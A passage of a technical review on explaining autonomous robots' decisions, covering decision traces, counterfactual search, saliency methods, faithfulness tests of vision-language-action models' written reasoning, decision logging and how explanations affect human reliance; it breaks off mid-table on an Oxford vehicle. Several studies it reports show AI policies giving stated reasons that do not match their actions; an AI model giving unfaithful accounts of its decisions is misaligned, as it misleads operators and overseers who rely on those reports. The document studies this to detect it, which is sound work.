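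There is little evidence about which kind of explanation people find most helpful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of the behaviour. The larger study suggests that these explanations may have done well because they were longer and more detailed. Luckcuck and colleagues advise developers to find out, before building the system, what users, regulators and others need from explanations.

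### A rover in a nuclear waste store

Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design in which a robot stores its reasons as it makes decisions. The robot makes high-level decisions using a *belief-desire-intention agent*, a program that chooses between plans by logical rules. The agent's beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing.

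Their example is a wheeled rover in a store where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. The rover visits a series of waypoints and takes a radiation reading at each. It must keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it changes course and goes to Waypoint C. The decision has four steps:

1. The rover's sensors measure its surroundings, and software processes the raw data.
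2. The agent turns the result into a belief that there is an obstacle on the way to B.
3. The belief triggers a plan that engineers wrote in advance. The agent abandons the trip to B and sets off for C.
4. A component called the Explainer stores the sensor data, the belief, the plan and what triggered it.

When the operator asks "Why Waypoint C instead of B?", the Explainer follows this stored trace backwards. The rover chose C because it believed an obstacle was in the way and it isn't allowed to hit obstacles. The Explainer can add an image of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check.

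The image is useful because the rover's belief could be false. If the sensors had picked up a reflection from a drum, the trace would still correctly record why the rover turned away. If a neural network interprets the sensor data, the trace also has a gap between steps 1 and 2, because it records the network's output but not the reasons for it. Luckcuck and colleagues use machine learning only for narrow tasks such as recognising objects, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

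The trace is complete only if the agent and Explainer receive all the information in the system. Other components may communicate directly with each other to avoid a bottleneck, but they must send the agent and Explainer a copy. If the rover had an emergency brake with its own sensor and no link to the Explainer, the Explainer could not explain to the operator why the rover stopped.

The system has not been tested. This is a vision paper, dated 20 October 2022 and posted online in June 2026, and it lists implementation as future work.

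### Asking about an action before the robot takes it

An inspector might ask the same rover, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The rover has never tried to go there, so the trace doesn't contain the answer. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a *dry run*, in which the Explainer instructs the agent to "go to Waypoint X" as a trial. The agent looks for a plan and checks its conditions as usual, but the rover doesn't move. Here the plan fails because X is closer to a drum on the map than the rules allow, and the Explainer reports that condition as the reason.

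This would let an inspector test safety rules without putting a robot near a drum. Developers could also run the agent in a simulated store before connecting it to the rover, and test each rule with an instruction that should fail. They would probably need to modify the agent so that the Explainer can trigger its reasoning on request.

A dry run tests the decision against the agent's current beliefs. Suppose the rover must stay 1 metre from every drum, and its map shows a drum 1.4 metres from Waypoint Y. A dry run would accept Y. If a worker has since moved the drum to within 0.6 metres of Y, the real trip would break the rule even though the agent reasoned correctly. An inspector therefore needs to know how the rover keeps its map up to date, and should repeat the dry run with different beliefs.

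Trying instructions one at a time can't cover every case either. An advantage of this kind of agent is that engineers can use *model checking*, which examines all the choices a program could make and tests them against a stated property. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. Like the dry run, this proof is about the agent's beliefs, so a rover with a faulty position sensor could still believe it had reached its goal when it was somewhere else.

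### Searching for the cause in a behaviour tree

Many robots choose their actions with a *behaviour tree*, a branching structure of checks and actions that the software runs through repeatedly. Some branches need every step to succeed, while others try alternatives until one works. Reading even a small tree takes specialist knowledge that most users don't have.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) converts a robot's behaviour tree into a *causal model*, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what, with a rule for calculating each variable from the ones that feed into it. Some arrows come from the tree, and engineers supply the others, such as one from a wet floor to wheel slip. The robot saves the state of the tree and its surroundings as it works, so the program can reconstruct the moment in question.

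To answer "Why A and not B?", the program keeps only the variables that can affect A. It changes one of them and recalculates everything that depends on it. If the result is B, the original value of that variable is a reason for A. If no single change produces B, the program tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

Suppose the parcel robot slows down if the floor is slippery or the corridor is dark, and tonight the floor is wet and the light is off. In the model, drying the floor or turning on the light alone makes no difference, because the other condition still slows the robot. Only changing both restores its normal speed, so the program gives both as the reason. If the explanation mentioned only the water, someone would dry the floor and the robot would still be slow.

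Love, Andriella and Alenyà describe an example in which a robot runs memory exercises. A caregiver asks why it ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence.

They tested a simulated version with a tree of 33 nodes and 26 variables. In each comparison they changed one trait of the simulated user, such as memory or attention, and checked whether the program identified that trait as a cause. The change altered the robot's behaviour in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the program found the responsible trait in all 196, taking 0.52 seconds on average.

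The test was easier than that result makes it look. The program returned nearly ten explanations per question on average, and as many as 37, and it passed if the right one was among them. The engineers also built the causal model to match the rules of the simulation. In a real building, engineers can't supply every arrow. If the model has no arrow from the wet floor to wheel slip, the program can still report that the wheels slipped, but it can't trace the slip to the water.

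### HEXAR: different explainers for different parts

A robot usually has several kinds of software, and users don't know which one caused what they saw. So they ask "Why didn't you go to the kitchen?" rather than "Why did pose estimation fail?" *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí et al., 2026) describes a system that gives each part of the robot its own explainer and sends each question to the most suitable explainer.

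They built it for TIAGo, a wheeled home-assistance robot, with five component explainers:

- For task planning, a language model receives the user's instruction, the plan, any errors and the status of each step.
- For navigation, a language model reads the navigation software's logs, after a filter has removed repetitive and irrelevant entries.
- For asking a person for help, a causal model finds a change that would have led to success.
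- For speech, a fixed template reports that an utterance was too long and ran out of time.
- For recommending a pizza, a method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice.

When someone asks about a decision, a selector first checks the robot's most recent plan. If the plan was invalid, the selector sends the question to the planning explainer, and if a step failed, to the explainer for that step. If nothing failed, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

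Love, Gebellí and colleagues set up 20 situations in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person who refuses to help. They ran and recorded each situation with three versions of the user's instruction, then asked three questions about each recording, which gave 180 explanations per method.

The evaluation compared HEXAR with two other methods that had the same information. One gave all the logs to a single language model. The other ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge their answers. Three of HEXAR's developers graded the explanations without knowing which method had produced them.

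| | HEXAR | All five explainers merged | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the root cause with no false statement | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The merged answers often contained the right cause along with an invented one. In one run, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason, while the merged answer also included a false claim that the plan was missing a trip to the kitchen to fetch the coffee. An operator who believed this would have looked for a planning fault that didn't exist.

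The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, the plan for delivering a book had left out the trip to the living room, and the user asked why the robot hadn't gone there. The selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. This is a fairly safe way to fail, because it doesn't give the user a false reason to act on.

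These results support using specialised explainers, but they come from one robot and from faults the researchers arranged. Each situation also had one main cause in one part of the robot. This version of HEXAR uses only one explainer per question, so it could give an incomplete answer when two parts fail together. About 13 in 180 explanations (7%) contained false statements, which may be tolerable for explaining a pizza recommendation but is a lot for an accident investigation.

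### Robots run by learned policies

HEXAR and the waste-store rover rely on separate components, plans or rules that people can name. A *vision-language-action policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, may have none of these. Its record might contain the image, the instruction and the motor commands, but no stored belief connecting the inputs to the commands. To explain an action, engineers have to experiment on the network or analyse its internal values.

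*Feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its influence on the action. With images, the result is often a *saliency map*, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a heat map laid over the picture.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, produce such a map by blurring parts of the image. They record the policy's action a for the original image, then create 100 copies with different random regions blurred. They run the policy on each copy k, which gives an action aₖ, and measure the change

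δₖ = ‖aₖ − a‖².

A region's score is in effect the average δ over the copies in which it was blurred. These scores could show whether the parcel robot stopped at the puddle because of the water or because of the ceiling light's reflection. If the robot drove on when the reflection was blurred but not when the rest of the water was, the reflection would get the higher score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks with a policy called π0.5. They measured how many of the highest-scoring regions lay on irrelevant background, such as walls and shadows. Across 41 tasks, success rates tended to be lower where the policy relied more on background, with a correlation of −0.77. Some tasks were unlike the training data, so unfamiliarity may have both increased the reliance on background and reduced success.

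One explanation took 5.18 seconds to produce, while the policy took 0.079 seconds to choose an action, so the method suits analysis after the event. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method can mislead when several different actions are equally good, and that its scores don't prove a policy's reasoning is correct.

Engineers who can inspect the network's internal values don't need to blur anything. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's *attention* values, which determine how strongly it combines each word of the instruction with each patch of the image. The method multiplies each value by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that value would alter the score of the chosen action. It then adds up the positive products to show which words and patches supported the action. It also covers earlier camera images, because a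 robot may stop for a television it saw a moment ago.

In one failed run, the navigation model was instructed to pass a stove on the way into a dining room but turned towards the stove. The analysis showed that the model had located the stove correctly but had given much more weight to "stove" than to "passing by". A heat map of the image alone would have highlighted the stove, making the model appear to be working correctly. The diagnosis is plausible, but the strongest evidence for it would be a rerun in which more weight on "passing by" corrected the turn. Yao and colleagues also applied the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and compared maps by eye on two routes.

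### Why one step may not explain the outcome

An input can change a robot's next movement without affecting whether the robot completes the task, because it may recover. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore measures the effect on the whole run. It divides a successful simulated run into phases at points where the robot's movements change. It then replaces one kind of input during one phase, for example by swapping the camera image for an average image, and runs the task again from the start. Later images come from wherever the robot has ended up, so the effects of the replacement carry through to the end.

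One method restores the inputs one at a time in 128 random orders and averages how much each one adds to the chance of success. In 25 of 30 robot-arm tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases, so a single explanation such as "the robot relies on its camera" would have been wrong for part of most of these tasks.

The method needs many runs. Three phases and three kinds of input give nine items to restore, so each order takes ten runs and the whole analysis takes 1,280. It also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same starting point, because a real hospital corridor can't be reset that way.

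### Causal models of a learned policy

Engineers can build a causal model of a learned policy from its behaviour. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a policy's actions and record how they affect its total reward, the score it was trained to increase. From these data they learn a model with fewer variables that responds to disturbances in approximately the same way as the full system. They apply the method to a robot that plays table tennis, among other tasks, and report that it can reveal biases and patterns of failure. The method is better suited to explaining why a policy tends to succeed or fail than to explaining a single stroke.

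A model of this sort is a stand-in for the policy. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs from the recorded behaviour of game-playing agents. It claims that the graphs are faithful to that behaviour, but not that they recover the agents' internal reasoning. This limits what a certifier can conclude from such a model. For example, a stand-in for the parcel robot that was learned only from dry corridors could predict every recorded action and still be wrong about what the robot does on a wet floor.

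### Changing the scene until the action changes

A counterfactual explanation of a learned policy needs a changed input that produces the foil. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) look for such an input by adding virtual obstacles. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, receives 180 lidar distances from all around it, plus the direction and distance to its goal. A learned policy turns these numbers into a forward speed and a turning speed.

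The user specifies the alternative action as a range, such as "any backward speed". A search program places circles and rectangles around the robot, calculates the lidar readings they would produce, and feeds those readings to the policy. It keeps the arrangements that bring the policy's action closest to the requested range, combines and varies them, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. Whole shapes are important because neighbouring lidar beams usually hit the same object. When Remman and Lekkas used a general-purpose method that changed the readings separately, the result looked like noise.

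The researchers had noticed that the robot often preferred to turn left. In a virtual scene with a box 2.5 metres ahead, they asked what would make it turn right. In all 100 answers, the obstacles were only on the left, meaning the robot would turn right if something blocked its left. This shows that the robot turns left by default, but doesn't explain how its policy acquired that preference in training.

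Remman and Lekkas also tested some of the answers with cardboard boxes. When the floor ahead was clear, the program predicted that an obstacle in front would make the robot reverse, and the robot did reverse when they put a box there. In another test, a large box stood in front of the robot, and the program predicted that adding more obstacles would make it drive forward. They added a second box to see whether they could cause a crash. The robot moved forward at first but then manoeuvred around both boxes.

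The counterfactual was correct about the first action but did not help predict the outcome. Kim and Park found the same weakness in single-step attribution. The searches took 40 and 206 seconds in these two tests, so the method suits developers and investigators, but not an operator waiting on the spot for an explanation.

### Accounts written by a language model

A language model can answer questions in ordinary words about almost any robot that keeps logs. Love, Gebellí and colleagues describe an earlier system, REFLECT, that uses the robot's plan, camera images and sound to summarise a run. It checks whether each step achieved its aim, then uses a language model to explain the failed step or a fault in the plan.

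The language model did not make the robot's decision, so it has to infer the reason from the evidence it receives. Love, Andriella and Alenyà point out that nothing guarantees its explanation will match the robot's actual reasoning. On TIAGo, the single language model missed the root cause in 27% of cases, even though the logs included plans and error messages. A learned policy may leave no such messages, so the language model would have less evidence and could more easily invent a reason.

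One remedy is to have the language model report the results of an experiment. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that lets users ask what would have happened if a learned agent had taken another action for a while, behaved in a way they describe in words, or followed another control strategy. The system then simulates the alternative, so the answer depends on the simulator's accuracy, which engineers can measure, and on the language model's wording.

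### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on what the person asking has access to.

| Method | Access it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored trace and dry run (Luckcuck and colleagues) | The agent's beliefs, plans and reasoning | Accepts false beliefs as they stand |
| Causal search of a behaviour tree (Love, Andriella and Alenyà) | The tree, saved states and engineers' knowledge of causes | Misses causes that nobody put in the model |
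| Blurring regions (Zhang and colleagues) | The image and permission to run the policy many times | Covers one moment |
| Attention and gradients (Yao and colleagues) | The network's internal values | Works only on networks of a suitable design |
| Replacing inputs over a whole run (Kim and Park) | The policy and a simulator that can restart identically | Needs a very large number of runs |
| Learned causal model (Kekić and colleagues) | Many runs with disturbed actions, and the reward | Describes general behaviour |
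| Virtual obstacles (Remman and Lekkas) | The policy and a geometric model of the sensor | Covers one moment |
| Language-model account | Logs, and preferably the plan | Can invent a reason |

A manufacturer can use any of these methods. If a supplier won't reveal the network's internals, a certifier can still blur images or add virtual obstacles, as long as the supplier lets it run the policy on inputs it chooses.

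To repeat a robot's decision, an investigator needs the exact version of the policy that was running and the sensor data it received. If the parcel robot saves only its speed and steering commands, or if its maker has overwritten the old policy with an update, nobody can repeat the decision. Before the robot enters service, developers therefore have to decide what goes into the decision record.

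## How can anyone check that an explanation is true and useful?

Engineers can use a decision record to test the robot's explanation of a decision if the record holds enough data for them to repeat that decision.

Suppose nearly everyone who stood in a corridor during the parcel robot's training was a cleaner with a yellow warning sign, so the robot's policy learned to stop for the sign. The robot later stops there for a cleaner standing next to a sign, and its screen shows "I stopped because a person was in my path." The sentence is clear and fits the scene, and the cleaner believes it. However, the software that wrote it had only combined a list of detected objects and the stop command into a likely sentence. When a visitor stands in the same spot without a sign, the robot keeps going.

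The explanation is not *faithful*, because it names the wrong cause. The decision record may still be *complete* if the robot saved the image, the options it considered, its choice and the stated reason. The explanation is also *intelligible*, since the cleaner understood it. Its *effect on the listener's decisions* is harmful, because the cleaner now thinks it is safe to step in front of the robot. Each property needs its own test, because a good result on one is little evidence of the others.

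### Removing the named cause

The basic test of faithfulness is to change the cause given in the explanation and see whether the decision changes. Suppose engineers find 40 recorded stops like this one, all with the same explanation. They erase the person from each image and run the policy on the result, then do the same with the sign. Erasing anything leaves slight marks that could affect the policy, so they also erase a patch of bare wall as a control.

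| Erased from the image | Policy chose to drive on |
|---|---|
| Patch of wall | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Person | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Sign | 34 of 40 (85%) |

With the control subtracted, erasing the person changed 5% of the decisions and erasing the sign changed 80%. The person alone was not enough to stop the robot, whereas a wet floor and a dark corridor were each enough to slow it. The last row shows this, because the policy drove on in 34 of the images where the sign was erased and the person remained.

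To score a whole set of explanations, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts a failure whenever a change to the input alters the decision and the explanation doesn't mention that change:

score = 1 − (unmentioned changes that altered the decision) / (all changes tested).

This score can be misleading when decisions rarely change. Suppose engineers test 200 changes, of which 10 alter the decision, and the explanations mention 4 of those 10. The score is 1 − 6/200 = 0.97, although the explanations missed most of the changes that altered the decision. The paper therefore also reports the share of decision-altering changes that the explanations mention, which a certifier should ask for. In this example, that share is 40%.

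### Robots that write their reasons before acting

Some vision-language-action policies write a sentence or more of reasoning, then choose a movement based on both the text and the camera images. The text may not be the reason for the movement. Researchers can test whether it is by editing the text while keeping the images the same, or by editing the images and letting the policy write new text.

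In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing driving models' written reasoning changes the path they plan. They reversed the decision in the text, swapped in a decision from another scene, deleted the text, or replaced it with meaningless filler. They then measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the effect of only paraphrasing the text, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

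For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had, on average, about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing the text's meaning had only about 3%. These two models needed some text, but its meaning made little difference. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on a third model, Alpamayo-1.5, at 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

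Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction given in its own unedited text. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may overstate the mismatch, because it checks only which side the path ends on, and a car that edges right on a left-hand bend can still finish on the left.

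These results show why agreement between text and action is weak evidence of faithfulness. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but rewriting the text barely changed the path, so both may have followed from the same images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a faithful explanation must be consistent with the action, but that a policy can write a consistent explanation and still compute the action without using it.

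When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model's text had named as important, the new text never mentioned it. This suggests that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while the path stayed about the same.

The same model's text may be a better guide to braking. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a program that detects faulty reasoning as Alpamayo 1.5 writes it and guides the text towards something more accurate. In 300 simulated clips where the uncorrected model had strayed far from the reference path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 clips it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance. These figures imply six more collisions with the correction in the other 588 clips.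 Still, correcting the text changed the driving, and the car slowed more after the corrected model wrote that it would brake. A certifier would need separate tests for explanations of braking and of steering.

Karnik and colleagues then tried the method on DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a robot arm. The reasoning became more accurate, but the arm's success rate stayed the same. In a separate test of 100 simulated episodes, the arm succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. When the text described an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved that way in the next ten steps only 9% of the time. It moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of these descriptions may have come too early, while the arm was still approaching the object, but that doesn't explain the opposite movements.

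Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a different result with the same policy. When its instruction was wrong, giving it correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate it had lost. Perhaps the policy uses the reasoning text mainly when the images and instruction don't make clear what to do. The results of a faithfulness test apply only to situations like those tested.

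An explanation that is faithful in familiar conditions may not stay faithful when the environment changes. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. They tested four planners, including one they had trained to keep its reasoning consistent with its actions. That planner's text and path both responded properly in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with about 4.5% (three) for the others. In one scene, a planner wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The rates are only a rough guide, because another AI model judged the responses and none of the planners had trained on generated images.

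### What TRACE records

These tests are possible only if the robot keeps suitable records. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a software design called TRACE that saves a record of every decision. It has four layers:

1. Semantic perception lists the objects around the robot. Each entry includes the object's type and position, the robot's confidence, and the sensor readings that support it.
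2. Belief reasoning connects these objects to conclusions, such as "the aisle is blocked", in a graph with probabilities.
3. Action synthesis chooses an action and stores the alternatives, the reason for the choice, and the conditions that would have changed it.
4. Execution verification compares the robot's actual movement with the intended one and saves the whole record with a timestamp.

In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker. The recorded reason was a pedestrian 1.5 metres away with a collision risk of 0.70. According to the record, the robot would have slowed instead of stopping if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

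Temel defines three measures of how complete the records are. *Evidence traceability* is calculated for each decision:

ET = (factors with a documented link to a sensor reading) / (all factors in the decision).

If a decision has four factors and the record links three of them to sensor readings, ET is 75%. *Temporal continuity* measures gaps in the log over a period:

TC = 1 − (total length of the gaps) / (length of the period).

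A minute of operation with 0.6 seconds missing has a TC of 99%. *Decision reconstructability* (DR) is 1 for a decision if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and 0 otherwise. Overall DR is the percentage of decisions that score 1.

### What the 500 simulated decisions show

Temel tested TRACE on 500 simulated decisions by a warehouse robot, 100 in each of five scenarios. The scenarios ranged from having a clear path to facing a forklift on a collision course. The simulation included faults such as missing camera data and damaged links between records. Temel reports an ET of 98.6%, a TC of 99.0% and a DR of 98.1%, and says TRACE added about 0.12 milliseconds of computing time per decision.

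The reported DR of 98.1% doesn't match Temel's count of failures. The paper says 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which gives 95.4%. The 98.1% is the average of the results for the five scenarios, but those results can't all be right either. Each scenario has 100 decisions scored 0 or 1, so its result must be a whole percentage, yet the result for the clear path is 96.6%.

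The count of 23 is easier to believe because it follows from the simulation's settings. Temel set the simulation to cut short 2% of reasons and to time out 2.5% of the calculations of alternative conditions. If these faults are independent, they should spoil about 22 of 500 records. The DR result therefore mostly reproduces the failure rates Temel chose, and is weak evidence of how often a real robot would lose part of a record.

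The paper also compares TRACE with LIME, attention values and SHAP, another method that scores inputs by their influence. It gives these three methods traceability scores of 20% to 35% and concludes that TRACE does substantially better. But Temel estimated their scores from each method's general design, without running the methods. LIME and SHAP score zero for continuity because they explain single predictions and keep no log, which was clear without an experiment.

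A more basic limitation is that all three measures check only whether records exist, not whether they are true. If the parcel robot used TRACE, its log could contain the person, a link to the camera image, the alternatives and the false reason, and still score 100% on every measure. The missing sign would not lower the traceability score, because the calculation uses only the factors in the log. Temel describes reconstructability as whether an independent engineer could work out what happened, but no engineer took part in the test. Temel also acknowledges that nobody has checked whether investigators find the records useful.

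An average can also be high even when the gaps fall at the worst moments. In the results for each scenario, only the forklift on a collision course had missing time, and losing one record there could matter more than losing fifty in an empty aisle.

TRACE's records would make faithfulness easier to test, because the stored conditions are predictions. Engineers could repeat the decision about the worker with the distance set to 2.1 metres and check whether the robot slows instead of stopping. Temel doesn't report trying this.

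### How much storage the records need

Temel estimates that storing each decision takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. At ten decisions a second, one robot produces 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. A fleet of 100,000 robots that keeps its records for six months, the period Temel takes from the EU's AI Act, would need more than 30 petabytes at the low end of that range and about 76 at the high end. Temel projects that compression could reduce the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, but hasn't tested this at scale.

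To save space, TRACE would keep full records for 24 hours. After that, it would keep them only for decisions the system had flagged and store summaries of the rest. If someone reported a near miss two days later and the system hadn't flagged it, an investigator would have only a summary.

A record of 2 to 5 kilobytes is also too small to hold a useful camera image, which engineers need to erase an object and rerun a learned policy. If the parcel robot saved one 100-kilobyte image with each decision, it would produce about 86 gigabytes a day. Developers could save images only around stops, alarms and near misses, but then they would have to predict which decisions people will later question.

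### What explanations do to the people who hear them

Researchers often measure how intelligible an explanation is by asking people to rate it. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), for example, 33 participants rated how useful they found six types of explanation of a robot's behaviour. Ratings can help a developer choose the wording, but they don't show whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

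*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. An explanation of a robot's advice should reduce both mistakes, but it may just make people more trusting or more suspicious in general.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated videos of a self-driving car. Each person saw the same driving with an accurate explanation, with a false reason (for example, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), and with both a false reason and a false description of what the car did. The table gives average ratings out of 10 and the share of answers in which people preferred relying on the car to driving themselves.

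| | Accurate | False reason | False reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Preferred to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The driving was identical and correct every time, so errors in the explanations alone made people think the car drove worse. Passengers with the same doubts could create a danger by taking over from a car that was driving well. The participants could compare the explanation with the road they saw, but the cleaner had no such comparison to make, because there really was a person in the corridor.

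*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on whether explanations help people catch mistakes. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. People made more correct decisions overall, but only because they accepted more advice and most of it was right.

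Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every piece of advice. If the advice had been right only 25% of the time, as it might be from a robot far outside its operational design domain (ODD), the same two changes would have lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points (0.25 × 4.7 − 0.75 × 2.3 ≈ −0.6). That figure is too small and uncertain to use as a prediction, but it shows that the benefit depended on how often the advice was right.

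More detail made people worse at catching mistakes. Participants who also saw what the system concluded from the photographs alone and from the written specifications alone rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for the others. They took agreement between the two conclusions as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the advice to be right just as often when the conclusions disagreed. A robot's operator might make the same mistake on seeing that the camera and the lidar agree.

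People judging car prices have more time and less at stake than someone supervising a robot, so the percentages may not apply to robot supervision. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) does provide some similar evidence from robots. Many participants followed a healthcare robot's recommendation over a person's memory even when they suspected a malfunction, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable.

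A developer who claims that explanations help operators catch errors should run a trial in which the robot is sometimes wrong. The developer should report separately how often operators accept correct decisions and how often they reject wrong ones, because overall accuracy can rise while operators become worse at spotting mistakes.

### Is a false explanation worse than none?

Temel warns that in safety-critical uses, unreliable explanations may be worse than none. Without an explanation, the cleaner would know only that the robot had stopped, and a safety engineer might investigate why. The explanation that a person was in the path seems to answer that question, so nobody looks further. That explanation could even end up in the assurance case as evidence that the robot detects people.

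Other researchers treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. *Vision* (2026) describes a process in which one method suggests possible causes and a counterfactual test then checks whether they matter. Similarly, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that researchers can confirm or refute an explanation of an AI model by changing the internal state that the explanation describes. In the corridor case, the false explanation would be useful to engineers because it would give them a reason to erase the person from the images. When the robot still stopped, they would know that something else was the cause and could test whether it was the sign.

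Which view is right depends on whether anyone will test the explanation before acting on it. A developer with the saved images can test it in an afternoon, and a wrong guess does little harm. The cleaner has only seconds to decide whether to step in front of the robot, too little time to test anything. For people in that position, a plain "Stopped" is safer than a reason nobody has checked. Developers could later add reasons for the kinds of decision whose explanations have passed tests like the one with the sign, and withhold them again when the policy or the surroundings change.

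## What do detection and explanation achieve together?

Suppose the parcel robot has a monitor that detects darkness, and its explanations have passed tests like the one with the yellow sign. One evening a lamp fails. The monitor raises an alarm and the robot slows to walking pace. A few seconds later, the robot swerves towards the left wall and gives the explanation "Box on the right."

An engineer learns from the alarm that the robot was working in lighting nobody had tested, so the trials of how well it detects objects may not apply. The engineer still needs the explanation to find out whether the darkness contributed to the swerve. The claim for using the two together is that detection shows when earlier evidence may no longer apply, and explanation shows whether the changed condition affected a particular decision.

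A changed condition affected a decision if the robot would have done something else without the change. To test whether darkness from a failed lamp affected a robot's decision to swerve, engineers could put the robot back in the same spot, with the same things around it and the lamp working. If it drives straight on, the darkness affected the decision, perhaps because the robot mistook a shadow for a box. If it swerves again, the darkness was not needed for the swerve, and there may really have been a box.

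A decision can also be dangerous because the change did not affect it. For example, the robot keeps its usual speed when there is clear water on the floor. The braking trials don't apply there, so the engineers have to repeat them. If the darkness caused the swerve, they have to repeat the detection trials instead.

### Four cases

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of changes, 80% of the explanations are faithful, and the two kinds of error are independent.

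| Case | Changes out of 100 | What an engineer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected, explanation faithful | 72 | Some earlier evidence may not apply, and the engineer can work out whether the change affected this decision |
| Change detected, explanation not faithful | 18 | Some earlier evidence may not apply, but the effect on the decision is unknown and the stated reason is misleading |
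| Change missed, explanation faithful | 8 | The stated cause did produce the decision, but nothing prompts the engineer to ask whether earlier evidence still applies |
| Change missed, explanation not faithful | 2 | Nothing reliable, and the robot seems normal until an inspection or an accident reveals the change |

In practice, the engineer doesn't know which row applies. A true alarm narrows it down to the first two rows, and the engineer can tell those apart only with a test, such as rerunning the decision. If there is no alarm, either the monitor missed a change or nothing changed. The engineer therefore needs to know from earlier trials how often the monitor misses changes and how often the explanations are wrong.

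A false explanation after a true alarm can be worse than the alarm alone, because the engineer may believe it and not repeat the trials in the dark. A faithful explanation that comes with a nearly black camera image can make up for a missing alarm, but only after the trip.

### Oxford's drive in heavy rain

*Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan by researchers at the Oxford Robotics Institute to build both detection and explanation into one vehicle, with support from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The vehicle, a converted Jaguar Land Rover, has the usual cameras and lidar, plus a scanning radar and microphones in the wheel arches, and it can use satellite images and weather data. It would continuously assess how well it was perceiving and navigating, including its *localisation* (working out its own position). It would then explain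 what it had perceived and how that had influenced its decisions.

They illustrate the plan with an off-road drive:

| Stage | What the vehicle does | Explanation it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rain | Enters an area it has never driven in, maps the surfaces from satellite images and plans a route. Radar refines the map at long range and the microphones refine it at short range | To the driver: it is taking a slightly longer route over gravel because there is water in the way |
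| Heavy rain starts | Registers a drop in localisation performance from the cameras. Sound indicates that the surface has changed, and a weather service confirms the rain | None yet |
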